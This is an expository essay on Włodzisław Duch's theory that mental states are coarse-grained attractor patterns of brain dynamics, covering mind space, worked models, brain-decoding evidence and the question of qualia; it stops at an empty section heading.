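# Włodzisław Duch's view of the mind as a shadow of neurodynamics

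## The claim and where it came from

"Mind as a shadow of neurodynamics" is Włodzisław Duch's name for his theory of how mental life relates to the brain. Neurodynamics is how activity in networks of neurons changes over time, which researchers describe with the mathematics of dynamical systems. Duch claims that conscious mental events, such as a sight, a memory or a thought put into words, are the strongest and most stable patterns of brain activity, seen in a description that leaves out nearly everything else. He offers the theory both as a way to get from measurements of the brain to statements about what a person perceives and thinks, and as an answer to the mind–body problem.

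Duch is a computational scientist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland. He started out in quantum chemistry, and the earliest meetings on his list of *Conferences and schools*, in 1977 and 1978, were on that subject. His method reflects this background. In 1993 he proposed building models of human concepts from bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions, as physicists often do with probability densities.

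The fullest recent account is Duch's *Multi-level Explanations in Neuroscience I* (2018), a long overview for physicists. There he takes up John Locke's definition of consciousness as the perception of what passes in one's own mind, and he thinks a brain could detect very little of its own activity. Brains are noisy, and their subnetworks compete, with the most coherent ones suppressing the rest. A pattern becomes conscious only if it stands out from the noise and lasts long enough to fall into a recognisable category. It can then link to a word or a movement, so that the person can say it, think it silently or act on it. In his lecture slides *Brains and limits of knowledge*, Duch notes that even the simplest visual stimulus activates more than fifty subnetworks, and calls the consciously accessible share of brain processes negligible.

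The choice of Locke's definition matters because, if consciousness is inner perception, an account of which patterns a brain can pick out in itself is already most of an account of consciousness. Someone who uses the word to mean the felt quality of experience will think that a good deal is still missing.

### States, attractors and basins

The theory's vocabulary comes from physics, and a marble in an egg tray illustrates most of it. Four numbers fix the marble's state at any moment: two for its position and two for its velocity. Its phase space contains every possible combination of those numbers, so it has four dimensions, and the marble traces a path through it as it rolls. Wherever the marble starts, friction eventually brings it to rest at the bottom of one of the cups. Each resting state is an attractor, and all the starting states that lead to it make up its basin. If the marble is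 knocked, it settles back into the same cup unless the knock is hard enough to send it into another.

The phase space of a brain has one dimension for every neural variable, so even a modest model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An attractor in this space can be a state of rest, a rhythm, or a pattern of firing that groups of neurons sustain by exciting one another. *Putting reins on the brain. How the body and environment use it* gives the standard reasons for treating the brain as a dynamical system, including its many feedback loops and the nonlinear response of its neurons. These features also make it possible for one network to have several attractors.

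In *Computational physics of the mind* (1996), Duch cites some early evidence from experiments in which John and colleagues trained cats to react to two frequencies of pulsating light. At frequencies in between, the cats' visual neurons went into one of the two learned patterns of activity, and the cats behaved accordingly. Two basins with a boundary between them would produce this result. This is decent evidence that a trained brain can settle on one of a few responses, but the claim that every percept and thought works this way is much larger.

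Unlike the cups of an egg tray, the basins do not stay fixed. In the simulations that Duch describes in 2018, the neurons tire, which makes a basin shrink and vanish shortly after the network enters it. Other neurons then synchronise, and the network moves to a new pattern, often one that shares features with the last. Duch treats this wandering as a model of the spontaneous stream of thought.

He also wants the mental description to preserve the order of events. His stated aim is an isomorphism, a correspondence that preserves structure, between brain states and mental states and between the transitions on each side. Taken literally, this conflicts with calling the mind a shadow, because an isomorphism pairs things one to one and a shadow loses information. Grouping the brain states first removes the conflict. If *b* is the full state of a brain and *m* = π(*b*) is its simplified description,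 where π is the simplifying rule, then many values of *b* give the same *m*. Someone who thinks of a horse on two occasions almost certainly does not have the same neurons firing at the same rates both times, but both states can lie in the same basin and so count as thinking of a horse. The correspondence holds between mental states and groups of brain states. Physicists call this kind of grouping coarse-graining, and the theory depends on there being a good way to do it.

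### Why the mind needs its own language

In 1996, Duch used an analogy from physics to explain why mental events need their own description even if they are patterns of neural activity. Hydrodynamics describes the flow of water in a river with concepts such as turbulence that have no place in quantum mechanics, even though every water molecule obeys quantum mechanics. Nobody infers that turbulence is an extra ingredient in the river. Duch argues that, in the same way, we cannot talk about mental events directly in the language of neural events, and cognitive science has to create a language that suits them.

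Duch works through the levels from the bottom up. Quantum mechanics and biochemistry cover molecular processes, up to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Classical physics is accurate enough for a single neuron, which modellers treat as an electrical circuit. Fairly uniform neural networks are adequate models of the maps in the cortex, which are about a centimetre across and in which neighbouring cells respond to similar features. Mind-like properties appear only when many such modules work together. At each level the scientist needs a suitable model and should also show, at least in principle, how it reduces to the level below. Duch does not expect one unified theory to explain cognition at all levels, but he wants psychology to remain connected to the brain.

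This is also why Duch dismisses quantum theories of consciousness such as those of the physicists Roger Penrose and Henry Stapp. Conscious perception takes from about a tenth of a second to several seconds. Assemblies of noisy neurons need about that long to cooperate, because synapses slow the signals between them. Duch finds it hard to imagine quantum processes that slow. He thinks quantum effects matter to groups of neurons only as a source of noise.

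The river comparison is a good argument for a separate vocabulary, but a weaker one for the claim that the reduction will succeed. Physicists can describe the pressure of a fluid in terms of the momentum of its molecules, but no such translation existed for thoughts. Duch's programme is an attempt to supply one. On his project page, *Platonic theory of mind*, he describes the goal as a series of approximations that lead from neurophysiological events to mental ones. The series should include an intermediate description that connects neurodynamics to inner experience. He contrasts this approach with theories that reduce behaviour to an automaton, a machine that steps through discrete states.

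### Earlier maps of the mind

The idea that mental life has a geometry predates Duch. Isaac Newton arranged the spectral hues as points on a circle, where closeness represents similarity in appearance. Violet looks rather like red, so the two are neighbours on the circle, though they lie at opposite ends of the spectrum.

Gustav Fechner gave sensations a numerical scale. His *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) built on Ernst Weber's measurements of how well people tell stimuli apart, and his law has the form

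*S* = *k* log(*I*/*I*₀),

where *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I* the intensity of the stimulus, *I*₀ the faintest intensity a person can detect and *k* a constant for the sense in question. Each doubling of the intensity adds the same amount to the sensation. Ernst Mach compared such a formula to a thermometer, which assigns a number to a state of heat. Duch thinks Mach underestimated the difficulty, since a sensation is the last step of a complex process and the formula connects only its two ends.

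In 1920 Erwin Schrödinger published three papers on colour vision that replaced Newton's circle with a curved space. In a space of this kind (a Riemannian manifold) the rule for measuring distance changes from place to place. The length *ds* of a small step is given by

*ds*² = Σ *g*ᵢⱼ(*x*) *dx*ᵢ *dx*ⱼ,

and the coefficients *g*ᵢⱼ depend on the colour *x* where the step begins. That suits colour vision, because a physical change that is obvious in one region of colour space can be almost invisible in another. Physicists then largely dropped the subject. Duch blames the excitement over quantum physics, to which Schrödinger himself soon contributed a good deal.

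Psychologists took the idea well beyond the senses. Kurt Lewin, a founder of social psychology, pictured a person as moving through a "life space" that contains needs, goals, moods and hopes, with forces that push the person towards some things and away from others. The picture had a long influence, and in his 2002 Nobel lecture Daniel Kahneman said he still drew on Lewin's analysis of how to change behaviour, fifty years after first reading it. Duch admires Lewin's ambition but objects that he used physics as a metaphor. Lewin inferred his forces from behaviour and described them in subjective terms, so nobody could measure them independently. Duch would define a psychological force as the probability of passing from one cognitive state to another, which researchers can estimate from a simulated network or recorded brain activity. He has continued to pursue this idea, including in a 2025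 conference talk titled *From Neural Coding to Psychological Forces*.

In George Kelly's psychology of personal constructs (1955), the axes of each person's psychological space are that person's own constructs. A construct is a contrast that someone habitually uses, such as between people who are safe to trust and people who are not. A table called a repertory grid records where acquaintances or situations fall on each contrast. Kelly meant this geometry as an alternative to logic in explaining how people decide. Therapists used it to model their patients, though Duch finds the resulting models very crude.

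Roger Shepard looked for laws that would hold in any such space. His best-known law describes generalisation. If a person or animal has learned a response to one stimulus, the probability that another stimulus will produce the same response falls roughly as *e*^(−*kd*), where *d* is the distance between the two stimuli in psychological space and *k* sets the rate of decline. Duch grants that Shepard's approach was quite successful in psychophysics.

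Duch thinks this tradition lacks a link to measurable brain processes. The psychologists used judgements and behaviour to place things on their maps, and quite different mechanisms could produce the same judgements. The cognitive scientist Michael Spivey did start from the brain. In *The Continuity of Mind*, he proposed treating mental events as continuous paths through a space built from the activity of neural assemblies, but Duch objects that this space has far too many dimensions to be useful. Duch wants a map like Kelly's or Shepard's, with a modest number of axes that mean something to the person, but with positions calculated from brain activity.

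### From the 1994 report to the present

Duch dates the project to 1994, when he wrote a technical report titled *A solution to the fundamental problems of cognitive sciences*, which was not published until 2001. In August 1994 he lectured on the mind–body problem at the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics in Munich. The next year he submitted "Transparent theory of consciousness: is there a problem?" to *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which did not publish it.

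*Computational physics of the mind* began as a lecture at a 1995 summer school on computing techniques in physics. It introduced computational physicists to the mind space, a space whose axes are features with a subjective meaning. Duch recalls that the journal's editor felt the need to prepare these readers, hoping they would "find inspiration in these more unusual contributions". Duch recommends that newcomers read *Platonic model of mind as an approximation to neurodynamics*, a 1997 book chapter. It places the theory at the end of a chain of approximations that runs from processes inside the cell to the whole brain, and applies the theory to experiments on how people learn categories.

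Duch presented the view to philosophers in 2012 in "Mind-Brain Relations, Geometric Perspective and Neurophenomenology", published in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. In 2018 he cited that paper and the 1997 chapter as sources for the phrase about the shadow. He used the phrase as the title of *Mind as a shadow of neurodynamics* (2019), a four-page contribution to a special issue of *Physics of Life Reviews* on the physics of mind. *Introduction to the special issue on physics of mind* (2019) lists a series of unsolved problems, including the one Duch's theory addresses, which is how first-person experience relates to third-person physiological data. His 2018 overview explains that researchers would project brain signals into a space of psychologically meaningful dimensions and treat the paths that fall into attractor basins as representations of mental states, which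 is what the title phrase means. "Concept Representation and the Geometric Model of Mind" appeared in 2022 in a journal of logic and rhetoric.

The thesis hardly changed over these years, though the tone changed somewhat. In 1996 Duch wrote that the model seemed to solve the fundamental problems of cognitive science. In 2018 he claimed an understanding of the principles of the mind–body problem, "but not all details", and said that a lot of work remained. By then he could also cite much better data, since researchers had begun to use brain imaging to recover what people were seeing or imagining.

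### The cave

The shadow metaphor comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which prisoners in a cave see only shadows on a wall and take them for real things. Duch writes that conscious mental events are "just shadows of deeper physical reality". The metaphor suits a theory about lost detail because a shadow keeps a body's outline but loses its depth and colour, and quite different bodies can cast the same outline. A shadow also moves only because the body moves. A person who looks inward, like the prisoners, sees the outlines but not what produces them.

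Duch takes the image of shadows from Plato's cave but nearly reverses its meaning. For Plato, the highest reality consists of unchanging Forms that the intellect grasps, and the physical world is an inferior copy. Duch treats the physical, noisy and always changing activity of the brain as the reality, and tidy concepts as its shadows. His account also needs no prisoner to watch them, because mental states are "interpreted and expressed inside the system itself".

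Duch once went further towards Plato. Near the end of the 1996 paper, he remarks that one may also argue for a universal mind space that contains, potentially, every mind object (his term for whatever region of the space stands for a percept, memory or concept). A brain would recognise some of these objects and copy them into a local space of its own. This sounds like the Forms again, and it seems hard to reconcile with *Why minds cannot be received, but are created by brains* (2017), in which Duch opposes the idea that brains receive conscious minds from elsewhere. The conflict goes away if the universal space is only a catalogue of possibilities, in the way that all possible chess games exist before anyone plays them, because brains would then receive nothing from it. On that reading, though, the universal space explains nothing, and the theory doesn't need it.

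In both 1996 and 2018, Duch also described mind and brain as two sides of the same coin. This image differs from the shadow because the sides of a coin are equally real, while a shadow is a lesser thing than the body that casts it. A shadow also has no effect on that body, but in the same slides where he calls the mind a shadow, Duch says that the mental level is autonomous and "allows for stronger causation".

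## How brain activity is reduced to a space of mental states

To turn the shadow from a metaphor into a model, Duch needs a procedure that begins with equations for neurons and ends with a map on which thoughts have positions. Duch described one in 1996. He begins with a model that the physicist Eduardo Caianiello proposed in 1961, in which a neuron is either active (*a* = 1) or silent (*a* = 0):

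*a*ᵢ(*t* + τ) = Θ[Σ *W*ᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ *a*ⱼ(*t* − *k*τ) − θᵢ].

The sum runs over all neurons *j* and over recent time steps *k*. *W* is the strength of a connection, θᵢ is the neuron's threshold, and Θ equals 1 when the bracket is positive and 0 otherwise. So neuron *i* fires if the signals that have recently reached it add up to more than its threshold. Caianiello identified thought with the activity these equations produce. A second set of equations changes the connections. A connection strengthens when the neurons at both its ends are active, weakens slowly through forgetting, and cannot exceed a maximum strength.

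Duch keeps this separation between fast thinking and slow learning. The connections hardly change during a single thought, so one can treat the attractors as fixed and follow the activity among them. He finds the rest of the model less useful, which left out the brain's specialised structures. Caianiello later admitted that the model explained nothing because it could explain everything.

### From neurons to mind objects

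The next step reduces the number of variables. Duch's best evidence that this is possible comes from the motor cortex, where each cell fires most for movement in its own preferred direction *u*ᵢ. Multiplying each direction by the cell's firing rate *A*ᵢ and adding the results gives a single vector, Σ *A*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, in place of hundreds of separate rates. In monkeys performing a mental rotation task, this vector turned while the animal was still working out where to move. Duch assumes that groups of neurons code colours, speech sounds and more abstract features in a similar way. Each of these features becomes an axis of the mind space.

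To map the space, a modeller disturbs the network, lets it settle, presents a combination of features and watches which attractor it reaches. Combinations that lead to the same behaviour form a cluster. Duch places a smooth bump over each cluster, and the sum of the bumps is the mind function *M*(*X*), where *X* is a point in mind space. *M* is above zero where there is a mind object and close to zero elsewhere. A low value of *M* means that an input is unfamiliar. Many neural networks instead divide the whole space among the categories they have learned, so they assign a category even to an input unlike anything in their training.

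The mind state *X*(*t*) is a point that moves uphill on *M*, with random kicks that represent neural noise. The word "horse", or a few features such as having a mane and eating grass, puts *X* near the horse object. *X* then climbs to the object's peak, where the remaining features of a horse are stored. This climb represents recall. Learning changes *M* slowly by adding objects, reshaping them or moving them relative to one another, while *X* can cross the space in a moment.

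The distance between two objects in this space reflects both how similar they are and how likely one is to bring the other to mind. When two objects are close, the neural network often passes between the corresponding attractors.

### A worked example

Duch illustrates the reduction with exclusive or (XOR), a rule that takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and gives an answer, *z*, of +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The correct combinations (*x*, *y*, *z*) are (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and the task is to find a dynamical system that has these four points as attractors.

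Duch starts with a landscape *V* built from all products of two, three or four of the variables. It has 9 + 27 + 81 = 117 coefficients. Training it on the four combinations, while keeping as many coefficients as possible at zero, gives

*V* = 3*xyz* + ¼(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)².

(The paper prints ½ instead of ¼, but its equations of motion require ¼.) The state moves downhill on *V*:

*x*′ = −3*yz* − (*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)*x*
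*y*′ = −3*xz* − (*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)*y*
*z*′ = −3*xy* − (*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)*z*.

At (−1, 1, 1) the sum of squares is 3. This gives *x*′ = −3 + 3 = 0, *y*′ = 3 − 3 = 0 and *z*′ = 3 − 3 = 0, so the system is at rest. The matrix of second derivatives of *V* at this point has eigenvalues 3, 6 and 6. These are all positive, so *V* rises in every direction and the point is stable. By symmetry, the same holds for the other three points. The only other rest point is the origin, which is unstable.

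The system can also complete a pattern. If it starts at (1, −1, 0), where the two inputs differ and there is no answer yet, *z*′ is +3 and the state moves toward (1, −1, 1).

Duch then replaces the equations with four Gaussian bumps, one at each correct corner. The bumps have 13 parameters, twelve coordinates and one shared width σ. If the bumps are narrow enough to stay separate, a state that starts nearer to one of the four corners than to the others ends up at that corner, as it does under the original equations.

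The drop from 117 parameters to 13 is less impressive than it looks, because many of the 117 coefficients multiply the same product (*xy* equals *yx*) and only 31 are distinct. The trained formula contains just two numbers. Duch's real gain is that anyone can see from the bumps what the system has stored.

The Gaussian bumps don't preserve timing, because the original system moves fast far from the corners, where the Gaussian landscape is almost flat. They would also lose any rhythm, because a point that only climbs can't return to where it started. The XOR system has no rhythm to lose, since its own flow runs downhill on a landscape. But networks of neurons often have cycles, and a density over features can show where a cycle lies but not which direction the activity moves around it.

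### A sniffing animal and a frightened rat

Duch's model of smell simplifies work by Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman on the olfactory cortex and has three layers of 100 units each. A parameter *Q* represents arousal, or how strongly brain chemicals amplify neurons' responses. Depending on *Q*, the network settles into a fixed pattern, repeats a cycle or becomes chaotic. Researchers had displayed this behavior by plotting the activity of two arbitrary neurons against each other. Duch objects that such a plot doesn't help anyone understand what is in the mind of a sniffing animal.

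Duch's alternative is a space with one axis for each type of receptor in the nose, where familiar odours are fuzzy objects. The point *X* wanders through this space until a steady odour draws it to the matching object. If no object matches the odour, a new memory trace starts to form. Arousal sets the size of the steps. When arousal is very low, *X* drifts almost at random and takes a long time to arrive. When it is very high, *X* jumps all over the space, which Duch identifies with panic. This comparison with panic is an analogy, and Duch presents no measurements from panicking animals. The jumps are random, whereas chaos in the network follows from its equations without any randomness, though the two may look alike.

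In the other example, a rat has learned that green light means tasty food and red light means an electric shock. One axis of its mind space is the perceived colour. The other runs from fear to pleasure, and Duch would measure stress by recording the arousal of the amygdala and the lateral hypothalamus instead of observing the rat's behaviour. Conditioning creates one mind object that combines red with fear and another that combines green with pleasure, so a mind object can join a sensation to an emotional response. Duch also thinks this picture makes the quality of the rat's experience obvious.

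### Watching a network move between words

For larger networks Duch needed a way to see the attractors at all. The standard method, symbolic dynamics, cuts the phase space into labelled cells and records the order in which the system visits them. With 140 dimensions, a single cut along each axis already produces 2¹⁴⁰ cells, or about 10⁴². Krzysztof Dobosz and Duch replaced the cells with overlapping bumps and called the method fuzzy symbolic dynamics. In the version that Duch gives in 2018, each coordinate of the simplified picture is

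*y*ₖ(*t*) = exp(−(*x*(*t*) − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (*x*(*t*) − μₖ)).

Here *x*(*t*) is the full state of the network, μₖ is a reference state such as the centre of a basin, and the matrix Σₖ sets the width and orientation of the bump around μₖ. The value is 1 at the reference state and falls towards 0 with distance. Two or three reference states are enough to draw the network's path on an ordinary plot.

Duch applied this to a model of reading with separate layers for spelling, sound and meaning. The meaning layer has 140 units, each representing a small feature of a concept. *Kurt Lewin, psychological constructs and sources of brain cognitive activity* (2017) reports that the network learned 40 words, and that a word in any layer called up its counterparts in the other two. The plots show dense clouds of points, where the activity fluctuates inside a basin, and a few scattered points between them. The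 scattered points are states too brief to activate a word, and Duch gives them no meaning.

Words with similar meanings, such as "cost" and "wage", have overlapping patterns and neighbouring basins. When Duch switched off the neurons' fatigue, the basins became narrow, the network handled distorted words poorly, and associations weakened. He also labelled 25 states and counted the transitions between them, averaging over ten runs. The network left "rope" 16 times, three of them for "post". Sometimes it got stuck in a loop between "tart" and "flan". Duch, Nowak and colleagues used the same plots in *Computational Approach to Understanding Autism Spectrum Disorders* to explore how faulty neurons might cause problems with attention.

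These simulations show that a network of neuron-like units can produce something like a chain of associations. They don't show how to derive meaningful axes from neurons, because the modeller assigned each unit a feature in advance. The coordinates *y*ₖ also measure closeness to whole states, such as the pattern for "deer", rather than features such as size or colour.

Other attractor models have been linked more closely to experiments. *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia* also represents "dog" and "cat" as overlapping patterns, and it uses the time the network takes to settle on a word to model a person's reaction time, which psychologists can measure.

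### How people learn categories

In his 1997 chapter, Duch analysed experiments on human categorization in terms of both neurodynamics and mind space. One study he cites, by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961), includes the XOR problem. Participants learned to sort eight items, which differed in three two-valued features such as shape, colour and size, into two groups of four. They learned fastest when a single feature decided the group, and next fastest when an XOR rule on two features decided it and the third was irrelevant. Groups whose members each resembled one typical item were harder to learn, and a rule that needed all three features was the hardest.

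The XOR system fits the second of these tasks, with *x* and *y* as the features and *z* as the group. People learn XOR faster than a grouping around a typical item, although plain distance predicts the opposite, because the grouping around a typical item keeps similar items together better. The usual explanation is that people learning XOR stop attending to the irrelevant feature, which in effect shrinks that axis. Nosofsky and Johansen report that a model which compares new items with stored examples accounts very well for the 1961 results, and they link selective attention to changes in judged similarity. Distances in mind space would therefore have to change with the task, and faster than the slow learning that reshapes *M*.

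Duch also cites an experiment by Douglas Medin and Stephen Edelson (1988) in which symptoms A and B indicated a common disease, and A and C a rare one. People shown A alone tended to diagnose the common disease, but people shown B and C together tended to diagnose the rare one. Basins can fit both choices if the common disease has a wide basin and the rare one has a steep basin around C. But this only redescribes the result unless the learning rule itself produces those shapes.

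A good fit to such data is weak evidence about neurons. In *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, Ashby and Rosedahl explain category learning through changes in connections from the cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In their model, training creates no new memory representations, whereas in Duch's it adds objects to *M*.

### Reading mental content from the brain

In 2018, Duch drew his evidence from real brains from studies that are now dated. Tom Mitchell and colleagues (2008) described nouns with 25 attributes and used them to predict the brain activity each noun would produce in a scanner. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues (2016) proposed 65 attributes covering the senses, movement, and emotional and social experience. Alexander Huth and colleagues mapped cortical activity for over 1,700 words and found the maps similar enough across people to allow reliable categorization.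 Tomoyasu Horikawa and Yukiyasu Kamitani (2017) could use brain activity to identify seen and imagined objects in categories absent from their training data.

Researchers can now decode whole sentences from brain activity. In *Mind captioning* (2025), Horikawa translated this activity into the internal features of a language model and used them to generate descriptions of videos that people were watching or remembering. That year, Erin Kunz and colleagues used electrodes in the motor cortex to decode sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying.

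This is strong evidence for part of Duch's claim. Brain activity carries enough information about what a person perceives or thinks to place that content in a space with far fewer dimensions than the brain has neurons. But a decoder only needs a reliable correlation between activity and content. The axes of the space come from texts, human ratings or an artificial network, and researchers then fit the brain data to them. Duch noted in 2018 that the semantics based on Binder's attributes did not yet rest on real brain activations.

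His mapping also requires the objects to be attractors and the movements of *X* to match the brain's transitions. Scanners that track blood flow are too slow to test this, and Duch concedes that they can't distinguish jumps between attractors from fluctuations within one broad basin. Electrical recordings are faster, and he cites a study that sorted them into four brief states and used the frequencies of transitions between them to tell apart patients with dementia, schizophrenia and panic disorder. That supports a coarse description of brain dynamics, but the method didn't require knowing what the four states meant to the patients.

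### Testing the simplification

Choosing the axes is a serious problem for the theory. Duch wants features that matter to the person, but he also thinks that people are very poor at describing their own mental states, so their reports can't settle which features those are. Researchers also can't assume that each feature has a fixed signature in the brain. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* reports that part of the temporal lobe represents whether something is alive with a code that is spread out and changes over time. Barrett and Miller (2026) treat categories as constructions that depend on prediction and on regulating the body's energy. If they are right, the objects in mind space may shift with the situation as well as with learning.

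Using distance to represent similarity also causes problems, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, while judgements of similarity aren't always symmetric. Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Transitions between thoughts can also be asymmetric. Duch accepted this in 2018 and suggested Finsler spaces, in which the length of a step can depend on its direction.

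Duch's own simulations raise a further difficulty. In 2017 he observed that the reading model usually moves between concepts that overlap only weakly. Neural fatigue would explain this, since a very similar concept needs many of the neurons that have just tired. But then the nearest thought is not the most likely to come next, so a single distance can't represent both similarity and association. In 1996 Duch had already allowed that matching the transition probabilities might require extra, internal dimensions. Fatigue looks like one of them, but it hardly has a subjective meaning.

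Harald Atmanspacher and Peter beim Graben propose a stricter standard for simplifications of this kind in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics* (2007). They argue that the neural description is necessary for the mental one but not sufficient. The researcher also needs the mental categories as a context for deciding how to divide the neural phase space, and the division must then be stable under the brain's own dynamics. Duch's position is close to their claim that the neural description is necessary but not sufficient. In *Reprezentacje umysłowe jako aproksymacje stanów mózgu* ("Mental representations as approximations of brain states", 2009), he writes that neural processes alone can't fully explain an individual mind, because its states make sense only in the light of the person's history.

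The requirement of stability is more demanding. A network whose activity settles permanently in one basin meets it easily, but would produce only one thought. For chaotic dynamics, Atmanspacher and beim Graben look for a "generating" division, in which the full sequence of labels picks out a single neural state. They think an ad hoc division is unlikely to have this property. If two researchers choose different axes ad hoc, it may then be impossible to translate their psychological models into one another.

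Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2009), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, turn the idea into a test that researchers can apply to data. A coarse-graining is adequate if the present mental state *m*ₜ contains all the available information that bears on the next one:

P(*m*ₜ₊₁ | *m*ₜ, *m*ₜ₋₁, …) = P(*m*ₜ₊₁ | *m*ₜ).

The reading model, described only by its current word, probably lacks the Markov property. Whether "tart" leads to "flan" depends on how fatigued the neurons for "flan" are, which in turn depends on the words that came before. Duch remarks that the past path changes a state even when the network returns close to it.

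Allefeld and colleagues look for groups of brain states that the activity rarely leaves. After a long stay in one group, earlier states add almost nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Their algorithm divides the recorded states into small cells, counts the transitions between cells and groups the cells so that the activity rarely moves from one group to another. In a recording of one person's brain waves, it found states that corresponded closely to the person's mental states, without using any information about them. But the method counts transitions forwards and backwards alike, so it can't be used to tell whether one thought leads to another more often than the reverse. Duch's reading model would be a good place to try a version that keeps the direction, since a modeller can record everything in it, including the fatigue of each neuron.

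## Feelings, the mind–body problem and mental causes

A model could predict every step in a person's train of thought without explaining how those thoughts feel. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of pain, qualia. In *Brain-Inspired Conscious Computing Architecture* (2005), Duch splits the problem of explaining them into three questions of increasing difficulty. The first is why people are conscious of some brain processes and not of very similar ones. The second is why sights, sounds and smells differ from one another in the particular ways they do. The third, David Chalmers's "hard problem", is why any of this feels like anything. Duch thinks most theories of consciousness fail to answer even the first question.

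### A rat tastes a new food

Duch's own answer starts with a rat that finds an unfamiliar food. It takes a small bite and has a fraction of a second to decide whether to swallow or spit. Relevant memories could be anywhere in its brain, so the taste has to reach the whole brain, which it does by entering working memory, the small set of active patterns that the rest of the brain can use. Modules that store similar experiences respond, and if the associations are bad, the rat spits. Emotional centres then release chemicals that make the cortex easier to change, which helps the rat remember the food, its smell and the place. The rat's body also reacts to any poison, and its signals add to the pattern in working memory. When the rat sees the food again, part of the episode comes back.

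Duch identifies feelings, or qualia, with "quasi-stable patterns of physical excitations of brain neural tissue" that cognitive processes create and that capture how the brain and body react. Two feelings differ because the brain can tell their patterns apart without words, and because each pattern evokes its own memories and leads to its own actions. Duch adds in *Neurophilosophical solution to the hard problem of consciousness*, a set of undated talk notes, that taste varies continuously and doesn't come in symbols. A rat still has to know the result of tasting something, and Duch thinks it knows this through the felt taste.

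This explains why a rat needs states that are distinct, widely available and useful for choosing an action. It doesn't yet explain why the rat feels them, since one can describe the whole process, from biting the food to spitting it out, without mentioning a feeling.

The account answers Duch's first question better. People learning to drive are conscious of nearly every movement, while experienced drivers are conscious of very few. Duch argues that as the learner improves, observations increasingly match expectations and stop winning the competition for working memory, until a few specialised modules run the task. He denies that the skill moves from a conscious part of the mind to an unconscious one. Mistakes still enter working memory, which is why he calls moments of failure "especially rich in qualia".

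### Does interpretation make a feeling or only change it?

Duch claims that there are no pain qualia without cognitive interpretation, by which he means the brain's use of memory to work out what a signal is and what to do about it. The cases he cites mostly support the weaker claim that interpretation changes feelings which have some other basis.

Duch's everyday example is habituation. The taste of ice cream fades as one eats it. Duch says the taste buds still supply all the information, but other things have filled working memory. However, receptors and sensory cortex also respond less to a constant stimulus, so the signal may have weakened. Even if it hasn't, the eater may still be experiencing the taste without attending to it. Habituation shows that a constant stimulus doesn't guarantee a constant experience, but it doesn't show what the experience consists of.

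In pain asymbolia, brain damage deprives pain of its usual meaning. Patients typically say that they feel the pain but it doesn't bother them. Duch attributes the condition to lesions in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which gives meaning to touch, and says that without interpretation the qualia "would be very different". That describes a change in the feeling, but if pain consisted only of interpretation, these patients should feel none.

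Expecting relief from a placebo also reduces pain, though Duch's claim that placebos can be as effective as powerful anaesthetics is too strong as a general statement. Part of the reduction happens because the brain sends signals to the spinal cord that block incoming pain signals, so the brain has less to interpret. Duch also cites Henry Beecher's 1946 study of wounded soldiers, many of whom reported little pain from serious injuries. Beecher suggested that this was because a wound meant escape from the battlefield. If so, the soldiers interpreted their wounds in an unusual way, and their case can't show what happens when interpretation is absent.

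Blindsight comes closest to supporting the strong claim. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess what is there correctly far more often than chance. Some visual information still guides their answers, but they have lost both the ordinary experience of seeing and the ability to comment on what they see, as Duch's theory predicts. However, the damage destroys a detailed sensory representation as well as access to it, so we can't tell from blindsight which loss removes the experience. Duch also describes the condition inconsistently, saying both that visual qualia vanish and that the patients feel "different qualia".

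### Identity, function and the two sides of a coin

In the talk notes, Duch dismisses the main positions on the hard problem in a line or two each. Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland think there is no real problem, and Duch answers that his mind is real. He asks panpsychists, who attribute rudimentary experience to all matter, why he isn't conscious in deep sleep. He says Chalmers's proposal that information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect is not an explanation. Identity theory holds that mental states are brain states, and Duch objects that "relations should be sufficient, mental level is autonomous".

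The last objection is odd, because Duch's definition of qualia is an identity theory. But he also thinks that two brains can share a mental state without being in similar physical states, provided the state has a similar place among each brain's other states. This is closer to functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. In *What can we know about ourselves and how do we know it?*, Duch rejects functionalism for relying on abstract representations and missing the richness of experience. He thinks the hardware affects what kind of mind a system has, so silicon could only approximate a human one. These views are compatible if a state's functional role includes every similarity, association and transition that a brain's physics produces, because very few other systems could then have that role.

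According to Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, every mental event is a physical event, but no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. Davidson also thought there could be no mental difference without a physical one, so Duch is mistaken when he attributes to him, in his notes, the view that the mental and the neural have no relationship at all. Their actual disagreement is about laws. Duch accepts that one mental state may correspond to different neural states at different times, but insists that similarities and association probabilities carry over from brain to mind. If they carried over strictly, there would be psychophysical laws of the kind Davidson denied.

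The view of mind and brain as two sides of a coin is similar to dual-aspect monism, a position in neuropsychoanalysis described by Mosri, Axmacher and colleagues (2016). Dual-aspect monism holds that mind and brain are one kind of stuff, which people perceive in two different ways.

Most of Duch's statements are consistent if each mental event is a large-scale pattern of brain activity and each kind of mental event is one of the groups of brain states that his isomorphism already requires. On this reading, a pattern belongs to a group because of its relations to other patterns. The mind is emergent because no single neuron has these relations, and autonomous because explanations of thoughts need the groups. Duch's 2017 statement that the mental pattern needs a material substrate but "cannot be reduced to physical reality" conflicts with this reading, because a pattern that is a state of the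 brain is already part of physical reality.

### Mind as a form of matter

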